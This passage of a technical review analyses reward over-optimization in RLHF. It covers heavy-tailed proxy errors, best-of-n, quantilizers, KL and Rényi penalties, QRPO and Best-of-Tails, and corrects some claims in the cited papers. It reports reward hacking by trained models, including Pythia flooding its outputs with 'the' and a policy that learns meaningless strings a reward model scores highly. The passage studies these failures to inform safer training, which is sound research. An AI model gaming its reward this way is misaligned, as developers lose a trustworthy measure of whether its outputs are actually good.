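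El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, obtained similar results for V uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, average V rises to a plateau as selection strengthens, which is 0.90 if the mean error is 0.1. With power-law errors, average V rises and then falls back to what it was without selection.

They also explain why proxy and true utility can become negatively correlated among the top responses. If X has a power-law tail with index α, responses with true utility v and a proxy reward above a high threshold m have an average proxy reward of

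m + (m − v)/(α − 1)

This decreases as v increases, because a worse response needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and power-law errors above a higher cutoff exceed it by more on average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how selective a developer can safely be. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the true goal, keeping less than the top 49% may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%. The rule is too strict for many cases. In one of their examples, where V also has a power-law tail, harm starts only at around the top 1 in 4 million.

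Suppose V and X have power-law tails with indices a and b, where b is smaller, so the errors have the heavier tail. The outcome then depends on the difference a − b. Responses that pass the threshold because V is above t add an amount proportional to t^(1 − (a − b)) to the average V. If the difference is more than 1, this amount shrinks to zero as t increases, as in Theorem 5. If it is less than 1, the amount grows without limit, so V still improves even though errors cause most of the extreme scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation turns negative whenever the errors have the heavier tail, but the constant in their formula changes sign when the difference is less than 1.

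They also tried lognormal errors numerically. V rose, fell and then rose again to a new high, but they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Theorem 5 applies to this case, so even if the second rise is real, V must eventually return to its base value.

Best-of-n behaves much like a threshold that rises with n. Kwa and colleagues simulated it for n up to 65,536, giving V twice the standard deviation of X whenever X had a finite one. With normal errors, V increased throughout. In five of the six combinations with Student t or lognormal errors, V peaked at an n of around 100 to 1,000 and then declined, and in the sixth it peaked at a much larger n. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which is so heavy-tailed that it has no finite mean, V never rose significantly above its base value.

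Zhang and colleagues are more positive about best-of-n. They prove that if the share of rewards above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, the average proxy reward grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). They conclude that best-of-n does not suffer severe catastrophic Goodhart, but their bound applies only to the proxy reward. Weibull errors with θ below 1 satisfy the conditions of Theorem 5 when V is normal, so the average of V still returns to its base value as n grows.

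### When errors depend on true utility

Theorems 4 to 6 all require independence, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found in experiments that optimizing too hard against small reward models reduces true quality. Light-tailed, independent errors would not cause this, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that responses with large errors also tend to be bad.

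Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. If V and X are jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b and covariance c, then

E[V | U = u] = u(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

They assume that V has the larger variance, which guarantees that a + c is positive, so V keeps growing with the proxy reward. Without that assumption, V can decline. For a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra unit of proxy reward lowers the average V by 0.25. KL-penalized training has the same problem, because the average V under the optimal policy is (a + c)/τ, or −0.5/τ here. A developer could at least notice this in advance, because such a proxy is already negatively correlated with V before training.

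A footnote by Kwa and colleagues contains an example that is harder to detect. V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This proxy is unbiased at every level of V and has a correlation of about 0.5 with V. But nearly all the highest scores come from mediocre responses with large errors, so V stays bounded as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of V as 0, but it is actually 1, because a response with V near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold than one with V near 0.

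Heavy-tailed errors can do more damage when they depend on V. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, V is exponential with mean 1, and large Pareto errors occur mostly when V is small. As the threshold for keeping a response rises, the average V falls toward zero, its worst possible value. They report that it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This is true at a given threshold, but if the developer keeps a fixed small share of responses, the average V roughly equals that share for any tail index. Keeping the top 1% gives an average V of about 0.01, compared with 1 for a random response.

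In the worst case, from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error's tail index falls from 4 toward 3 as V gets worse, while its mean stays at zero and its variance is the same at every level of V. As selection becomes stricter, the average V goes to minus infinity, and an audit that checked only the error's mean and variance would not detect the problem.

Another simulation involved a recommender system whose developer underestimates how strongly its recommendations change users' tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the estimated and actual scores had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the highest estimated score had an actual score of 986, while the highest actual score was 56,539.

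A light tail is not enough to make a reward safe to optimize, because even a bounded reward on a handful of outputs can produce the same rise and fall in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for a proxy that gives high scores to rare, low-quality outputs. The base distribution has an average true reward of 0.31. As β increases, the average for the KL-penalized optimum rises to 0.67 and then drops to 0.40 at β = 20. The average for best-of-n peaks at 0.68 and then approaches 0.10 as n grows.

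### What a quantilizer guarantees

If hidden harm is never negative, a quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times the reference model's. This bound holds even if the harm is not independent of the proxy.

In the worst case of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, −V is exponentially distributed with mean 1 under the base distribution. If the harm is −V, the guarantee implies that the average V of a 0.01-quantilizer is at least −100. Even selecting the worst 1% of responses would give an average V of only −5.6. The general bound is looser because it holds for any distribution of harm.

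A KL limit protects against rare disasters much less well than a quantilizer does. A policy can raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in a thousand while diverging from the base policy by only 0.0059 nats. A 0.01-quantilizer can diverge by 4.6 nats, but it never makes a disaster more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base policy.

A comment on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* argues that this kind of theorem was the important part of the work on quantilizers, since RLHF's KL penalty already keeps a policy close to a safe one. The theorem is useful only if the base distribution is safe, and it gives no finite bound on harm if that distribution's expected harm is infinite. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

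A developer who knew the distributions of V and X could do better than sample from the top fraction. They could calculate the average V at each level of proxy reward and pick a response at the best level. For a standard normal V and Pareto errors with α = 2, the best level is around the 90th percentile, where V averages about 1.03. The best quantilizer averages only 0.85, because it also samples responses with higher scores, many of which are high because of large errors.

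This approach gives up the quantilizer's guarantee and is sensitive to mistakes about the tail. A developer who wrongly believes that the errors are normally distributed will calculate that the highest-scoring response is the best choice. But if the errors are Pareto, the highest-scoring of 10,000 responses has an average V of only about 0.03. The developer would need to know the far tail of the error distribution, which is the hardest part to estimate from a sample.

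Other work also finds that developers should limit how hard they select. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a softened best-of-n that chooses among the n draws by softmax. When the proxy is imperfect, the paper's bounds imply that each n has a best finite β. Hsu and colleagues argue that the tail of the proxy reward for each prompt should determine how hard to select.

### Whether training finds these policies

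Theorem 3 shows only that bad policies with high reward exist. Kwa and colleagues stress that these policies are one family among many, and that training dynamics determine which policy a developer gets. They think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow without limit, in which case V might grow too.

If the developer caps the KL divergence at K instead, the proxy reward alone does not determine the average V. A policy can get arbitrarily high proxy reward from extreme errors while using a negligible part of K. It can use the rest to improve V, or it can leave V unchanged. For a standard normal V, the average can therefore be anything from 0 to nearly √(2K).

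Kwa and colleagues nevertheless expect V to end up near its base value under a KL cap. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits use up more of the KL divergence the cap allows, so the policy must either give up quality or exploit the reward model less often. Once exploits provide most of the reward, giving up quality lowers the reward less than reducing their frequency would.

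The policy also has to find the exploits. In the Pareto example with a threshold of a million, the reference model produces a response above the threshold only once in 10^12 samples. Training by trial and error would almost never sample one unless smaller errors led to larger ones step by step.

In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues trained the small language model Pythia 1B with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They treated a reward model's score as the true utility, and the proxy reward was this score plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence near a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more often than usual. Later, the model's responses consisted largely of "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping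 the rewards would have prevented this.

With ordinary reward models, the KL penalty does help. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize posts, using either a KL penalty or a bonus for entropy (randomness). At a learning rate that worked well with the KL penalty, the runs with the entropy bonus quickly over-optimized the reward at every size. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did so even at a learning rate 20 times lower. The KL penalty grows as a policy drifts from the reference model and pulls it back, whereas the entropy bonus rewards responses to which the policy assigns low probability. Each configuration had only one run, so some of the differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

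Zhang and colleagues tested how a heavier tail affects KL-penalized training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the scores of a small reward model, raised to a power κ with their signs kept, and scored the results with a stronger reward model. When κ was above 1 (they tried 6, 8 and 10), the stronger model's score first rose with KL divergence and then collapsed, while the training reward generally kept rising.

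Raising scores to a power does not change their order, so best-of-n or a quantilizer would pick the same responses for every κ. The collapse must come from how the KL-penalized objective uses the size of the scores. But a higher power also makes large scores larger. With κ = 8, a score of 2 becomes 256, so a penalty weight of 1 restrains the policy much less. Plotting the results against KL divergence only partly separates this effect from the effect of the tail's shape.

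In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the reward model's scores unchanged and trained a policy to attack it. The reward model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, received only the policy's token IDs, without the prompt, so the policy could search for meaningless strings with high scores. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has. The training reward kept rising with KL divergence, but the score from a separate reward model rose at first and then declined. A reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text can therefore produce much more extreme scores once a policy is trained to find them.

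## Training with stricter penalties or quantile rewards

A developer who suspects that the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail can change the penalty, change the reward, or leave the model unchanged and select among its responses. Each option can avoid an infinite normalizer, at least for some tails, but none corrects a reward model that ranks bad responses above good ones.

### Penalizing large probability ratios

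KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio p/μ, so making a response a million times as likely adds only 13.8 to its term in the average. The Rényi divergence of order ρ averages a power of the ratio instead:

D_ρ(p‖μ) = (1/(ρ − 1)) log E_μ[(p/μ)^ρ]

The Rényi divergence of order ρ between p and μ approaches KL divergence as ρ goes to 1, and it never decreases as ρ rises. At ρ = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the variance of p/μ under μ. As ρ goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest value of p/μ, which a quantilizer limits.

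Rényi divergences of higher order penalize increases in the probability of rare disasters more heavily. In the earlier example, raising the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in a thousand gives a KL divergence of 0.0059 nats. The same change gives a Rényi divergence of 0.69 nats at order 2, 3.5 at order 3 and 6.9 as the order goes to infinity.

Zhang and colleagues derive the policy with the highest expected utility within a fixed budget of Rényi divergence:

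p(x) ∝ μ(x) · (U(x) − t)₊^(1/(ρ − 1))

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero, and the threshold t is set so that the policy uses the whole budget. (If the budget is large enough to always pick the best options, the policy simply does that.)

The developer chooses each option's ratio w = p/μ to maximize (U − t)w − λw^ρ, where t and λ are the multipliers for the total-probability and budget constraints. Setting the derivative to zero gives the formula, in which w^(ρ−1) is proportional to U − t. With KL divergence, the penalty is λw log w instead, so log w is linear in U and w is exponential in U.

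A power grows much more slowly than an exponential, which limits the weight given to extreme values. With t = 0, an option worth 1,000 has 10 times the weight of one worth 100 at order 2, and 3.2 times at order 3. Under the exponential with τ = 10, it has about 10^39 times the weight. Zhang and colleagues attribute this limiting effect to the truncation at t, but truncation only removes the worst options.

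When t = 0, the formula is the ratio rule with γ = 1/(ρ − 1). Unlike the ratio rule, a Rényi budget doesn't need utilities to have a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to every utility shifts t by the same amount.

### Which tails each penalty can handle

For a Pareto tail, the Rényi weights grow like U^(1/(ρ−1)), so they can be normalized if α is above 1/(ρ − 1). Expected utility involves one more power of U, which makes the exponent ρ/(ρ − 1). The policy therefore has a finite expected utility only if

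α > ρ/(ρ − 1)

The divergence requires the same moment to be finite. For order 2 the condition is α > 2, so a chi-squared limit requires utility to have finite variance. The condition is α > 1.5 for order 3 and α > 1.11 for order 10. No order helps if α is 1 or less, because the mean is then infinite under μ itself.

The next table gives these divergences, in nats, for the earlier construction, which moves probability to utilities above a threshold t until mean utility rises by 20. Utilities are Pareto with α = 2.

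| Threshold t | KL | Order 1.5 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0105 | 0.55 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 0.062 | 4.6 | 10.4 |

A penalty of order 1.5 fails in the same way as KL, only more slowly. At order 3, the penalty rises with the threshold, so extreme exploits aren't worthwhile. Order 2 is on the boundary for α = 2. The penalty for this construction stays constant as the threshold rises, but a policy that spreads its extra probability over many thresholds can still get unlimited reward, however small the limit on the penalty.

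When the condition holds, a best policy exists. For α = 2 and order 3, the best policy within a budget of 0.26 nats has t = 0 and a mean utility of 3, compared with 2 under μ.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the optimal ratio p/μ under penalties of the form E_μ[f(p/μ)], where f is convex. The ratio equals (f′)⁻¹((U − λ)/τ), where the constant λ makes the probabilities add to one. How fast f′ grows therefore determines which utility tails a penalty can handle.

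| Restriction | How p/μ grows with U | Upper tail it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(μ‖p) | τ/(λ − U) | bounded utility |
| Usual KL, KL(p‖μ) | like exp(U/τ) | finite mean of exp(U/τ) |
| Chi-squared, alone or added to KL | like U | finite variance |
| Rényi budget of order ρ | like U^(1/(ρ−1)) | finite moment of order ρ/(ρ − 1) |
| Cap on p/μ | constant above a threshold | finite mean |

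Forward KL is a worse choice than the usual KL here because it fails for any utility without an upper bound, even a normally distributed one. Moving a share ε of the probability to extreme options adds at most about ε to the penalty, however rare those options were. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, another alternative on Wu and colleagues' list, has the same flaw.

Plain chi-squared does not meet the conditions of their formula, because it can give some responses a probability of exactly zero. Adding a KL term fixes this by keeping every probability positive, and the chi-squared term dominates when the ratio is large. Wu and colleagues also prove regret bounds for learning from preferences under such penalties, but they assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the bounds don't apply to heavy-tailed rewards.

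### A budget works where a penalty may not

The formula from Zhang and colleagues maximizes expected utility within a budget, but their training objective subtracts τD_ρ from the expected reward. When utility is heavy-tailed, this objective has no maximum for any order ρ.

A policy that samples only from options with utility above t has a ratio p/μ of 1/S(t) on those options and zero elsewhere, so its divergence from μ is log(1/S(t)) at every order. For a Pareto tail with α = 3, the divergence is 3 log t and the policy's mean utility is 1.5t. At τ = 1 and t = 100, the objective is 150 − 13.8, or about 136, and it keeps growing with t.

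The cause is the logarithm in the definition of D_ρ. The chi-squared divergence of the same policy is 1/S(t) − 1, or about t³, which soon outgrows 1.5t. A developer who wants a fixed penalty weight should therefore penalize the chi-squared divergence rather than its logarithm.

A Rényi penalty still improves on a KL penalty when the moment condition holds. The bad policies it fails to rule out are far from the reference model μ, so a developer who tracks the divergence would notice them. Under a KL penalty, bad policies can be almost indistinguishable from μ.

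Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much proxy reward a policy can gain at a given Rényi divergence:

gain ≤ C · (2^(1/θ) · [D_ρ + c]^(1/θ) + 2)

The bound assumes a sub-Weibull tail, meaning that the share of rewards more than x from the mean falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale. C measures that scale, and c depends only on ρ and θ. Power laws and the lognormal do not satisfy this assumption for any θ, so the theorem does not cover either of the main heavy-tailed examples used so far.

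The constants are also very loose. For θ = 1/2 and order 2, c is about 9.1, so the bound is about 335C even when the policy equals the reference model and the gain is zero. The theorem is useful for understanding how the gain can grow with divergence, but not for estimating its size.

A simpler bound does cover power laws. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits any policy's gain in average reward to σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under μ and χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from μ. For a Pareto tail with α = 3, σ is 0.87, so a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 gains at most 0.87. The same inequality limits how much the average true utility V can fall, using the standard deviation of V. Bounding the KL divergence doesn't limit this fall when V has a heavy lower tail.

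### Experiments with Rényi penalties

In the earlier experiments with rewards raised to a power, the score from a stronger reward model, the evaluator, collapsed under a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues also ran these experiments with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on conversations, then trained it for up to 1,500 steps with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones.

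Under the Rényi penalties, the evaluator's score typically rose and levelled off, and it kept increasing with the training reward.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the order ρ, because the penalty weight τ was 1 in every run. Since D_ρ never decreases with ρ, a higher order penalizes the same policy at least as heavily. Some of the extra stability may come from this stronger penalty, and a KL run with a larger τ might also have levelled off. A fairer test would tune τ separately for each order.

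High-order divergences are also hard to measure. Estimating D_10 from a policy's own responses means averaging the ninth power of a probability ratio, so a few responses can dominate the estimate. Zhang and colleagues estimated the divergence on only 16 prompts at each evaluation.

In a check that replaced the powers with added Weibull noise, the Rényi runs were again stable, but there was no KL run for comparison. The noise also had a mean of zero for every response, so unlike a reward model's fixed errors, it didn't make any particular response look better on average.

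The evidence that the powers made the tail heavier is also only partly relevant. Zhang and colleagues quote averages of exp(−0.4U), which measure the lower tail, and a heavy lower tail does not harm the normalizer. At power 8 with KL, the average was about 5.8 million, compared with 1.8 for the original rewards. However, their plots do show larger extremes in both directions.

The same contrast appeared in policies trained to attack a reward model. The score from a separate reward model eventually fell under the KL penalty but levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. The targeted rewards also had fewer extreme values under the Rényi penalties, especially at order 4. The penalty weight was again 1 throughout.

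Training on quantile rewards would also test the role of the tail. Raising rewards to a power preserves their order, so with quantiles the runs at powers 1, 6, 8 and 10 would differ only by chance. If the evaluator's score still collapsed, the cause would have to be the ranking of the responses rather than the size of the rewards.

### Training on quantile rewards

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), from Matrenok and colleagues, replaces the reward with its quantile Q under the reference model and keeps the KL penalty. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

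τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) = Q(y) − τ log Z

For a continuous reward, Z = τ(exp(1/τ) − 1) for every prompt. The right-hand side is therefore a known target for each response, and training becomes a regression:

1. For each prompt, sample n responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Take a training response from any source, score it, and record its probability under the reference model.
3. Set Q to the share of the n reference responses that score no higher.
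4. Compute the target Q − τ log Z.
5. Adjust the policy to reduce the squared difference between the target and τ log(π/μ).

Matrenok and colleagues' code omits the −1 from Z, so the target becomes Q − 1 − τ log τ. This makes almost no difference at τ = 0.1, but at τ = 1 it raises log Z from 0.54 to 1.

Suppose τ = 0.1 and a response scores at least as well as 19 of 20 reference responses. Its Q is 0.95 and the target is 0.18, so training should make it exp(1.8), or about 6, times as likely. A response with Q = 0.5 should become about 15 times less likely. Training raises the probability of only those responses with Q above 0.77, which are the top 23% of the reference model's responses. At τ = 0.01, it raises the probability of only the top 5%.

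At QRPO's exact optimum, no response is more than about 1/τ times as likely as it is under the reference model. QRPO therefore has a guarantee like a quantilizer's. If hidden harm is never negative, its expected value at τ = 0.1 is at most about 10 times the reference model's.

The guarantee weakens if the developer repeats the procedure with the trained model as the new reference, which Matrenok and colleagues suggest once the policy has moved far from the original reference. They show that N rounds at τ have the same optimum as one round at τ/N, but their proof assumes that the reward stays fixed. If the developer recomputes the quantiles each round, two rounds at τ = 0.1 can make a response 100 times as likely, compared with at most 20 times for a single round at τ = 0.05.

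The developer can also apply a function f to the quantile before training. The normalizer is then the integral of exp(f(t)/τ) from 0 to 1. Using log Q gives best-of-n with n = 1 + 1/τ, and using the inverse of the normal distribution function gives normally distributed rewards. The normalizer is finite whenever f has an upper bound, but without one it can be infinite again, as in the tail-power model. In preliminary experiments, log Q performed slightly worse than Q.

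### How QRPO performed

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that avoid the normalizer by comparing two responses to the same prompt. DPO (direct preference optimization) uses which response is preferred, while REBEL uses the difference between the two rewards. SimPO also uses preferences, but it adjusts for length and doesn't need a reference model. The researchers trained 225 models with each method.

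The table gives average pass rates on LeetCode programming problems and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic chat benchmark. Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback are the chat training datasets. All figures are percentages.

| Method | LeetCode, Llama 8B | Chat, Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Chat, Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Chat, Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Chat, Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
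| Before training | 20.9 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| DPO | 30.2 | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 26.1 | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| SimPO | 22.3 | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| QRPO | 32.7 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

QRPO was clearly ahead on Llama with UltraFeedback, but the results on Mistral were close. On LeetCode, QRPO led DPO by 2.5 points, with error margins of 1.0 for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO. The LeetCode test set was also small, because the researchers used half of the 228 held-out problems to choose hyperparameters.

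These results show that a developer can train on one response at a time, with an exact normalizer, and match or beat methods that need pairs. How much the exact normalizer contributed is still unclear. REBEL is the closest comparison, since it also uses the sizes of the rewards, but QRPO differs in using quantiles and in learning from single responses. Training REBEL with quantile rewards would separate the effects of these two differences.

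The best chat models were also far from the optimum that the formula describes. For Magpie-Air, QRPO used one reference response per prompt, so the estimated Q was always 0 or 1. Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results at τ = 0.0003, where the target log ratio for a response that scores below its reference is about −3,300. No practical training run would reach that target. The regression averages out some of the noise in Q, but the policy's success depends on how it generalizes from partly fitted targets.

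Using more reference responses helped when the training responses came from the reference model. It helped little when the training responses came from a stronger model, because nearly all of them already scored above the reference responses.

Their theoretical case for quantiles compares the noise in the two targets. With 10 reference responses, the standard error of Q is at most 0.16. For the raw reward, they use a formula for the noise in log Z that holds only for samples as large as the 10^40 discussed earlier. With 10 draws from a standard normal and τ = 0.1, the estimate of τ log Z is typically around 1.3, give or take 0.6, while the true value is 5. The estimate's downward bias is therefore a bigger problem than its noise.

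None of these experiments tests heavy-tailed rewards. The LeetCode reward is the share of test cases that a program passes, so it lies between 0 and 1, and its normalizer is finite at every τ without any transformation. Pass rates also produce ties. If all 20 reference programs fail every test, another program that fails every test has Q = 1, and training makes that program more likely. A developer could avoid this by applying the correction for ties described earlier or by skipping such problems.

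A finite normalizer also doesn't stop true utility from falling as selection gets stronger. Suppose V is standard normal and the errors are Pareto with α = 2, as in the previous section. At the exact QRPO optimum, V averages about 0.72 at τ = 0.1, 0.28 at τ = 0.01 and 0.08 at τ = 0.001. A smaller τ means stronger selection, so the values of τ that did best on chat would be a poor choice for a reward model with errors like these.

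### Selecting among responses instead of training

With best-of-n, the developer doesn't need to train a policy or compute a normalizer. The density nt^(n−1) of the chosen quantile also gives its Rényi divergence from the reference model. Raising the density to the power ρ and integrating gives

D_ρ = (1/(ρ − 1)) log[n^ρ / (ρ(n − 1) + 1)]

for a continuous reward, and this never exceeds log n. For n = 12, the divergence is 1.57 nats for KL, 1.83 at order 2 and 2.48 in the infinite limit. Best-of-n therefore keeps every order under control at once, which KL-penalized training does not.

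Combined with the reward bound from Zhang and colleagues, this gives the limit mentioned earlier of (log n)^(1/θ) on the average proxy reward. For a Pareto tail, the average grows like n^(1/α) instead. An experiment of ordinary size may not show the difference. With 1,000 draws, the best reward averages 56 for a Pareto with α = 2 and 58 for a Weibull with θ = 1/2, but with a million draws, the averages are about 1,770 and 209.

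Hsu and colleagues adjust the selection rule to each prompt. Their method, Best-of-Tails, uses the Hill estimate κ̂ described earlier, which is large when many of the n scores, scaled from 0 to 1, are close to the maximum. It then sets an order between 1 and 2:

ρ = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts. Finally, it picks one of the n responses with probability proportional to

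[1 + (ρ − 1)U/τ]^(1/(ρ − 1))

At order 1 this is a softmax, which strongly favours the top score. At order 2 the weight is linear in the score, which makes selection much more cautious. Hsu and colleagues argue that cautious selection works better when many responses score near the maximum, because the scores there are unreliable and aggressive selection gains little. They argue that more aggressive selection is needed to find high-scoring responses when they are rare.

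The experiments tested Best-of-Tails on three sets of mathematics and science questions with three small language models and four reward models, and on open-ended instructions with a fourth language model. The value of n ranged from 1 to 1,024, and the results are averages over 10 trials. Best-of-n and the softmax often improved at first and then lost accuracy as n grew. The linear rule avoided this decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached higher accuracy than the linear rule without a later decline, although in some combinations it only matched best-of-n or the linear rule.

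The selection rule differs slightly from the exact solution of the objective it is derived from. That objective penalizes the Tsallis divergence, which uses the same moment of p/μ as the Rényi divergence but without the logarithm. Its optimum, like the Rényi optimum, has a threshold t that depends on the prompt. The algorithm doesn't adjust t for each prompt and in effect fixes it at −τ/(ρ − 1), below every possible score.

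This matters a great deal when τ is small. Suppose two equally likely responses have scores of 0.95 and 0.75, and τ = 0.01. The stated objective favours picking the better one practically always, at every order from 1 to 2. The algorithm picks it practically always at order 1, but only 61% of the time at order 1.5 and 56% at order 2. Much of the method's caution therefore comes from the missing threshold, not from the change of divergence. That caution may still be useful, but the theory doesn't explain it.

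Best-of-Tails also isn't designed for power-law rewards. Suppose rewards are Pareto with α = 2, and the developer caps them at 1,000 and divides by 1,000 to fit the scale. In a typical sample of 1,024 responses, nearly all scores are close to 0 and almost none are near the maximum, so κ̂ is only about 0.006. With κ₀ = 0.1, the value Hsu and colleagues used for open-ended instructions, the order is about 1.05. The method would therefore strongly favor the highest-scoring responses, although the highest scores are the most likely to be errors if the heavy tail comes from the reward model.
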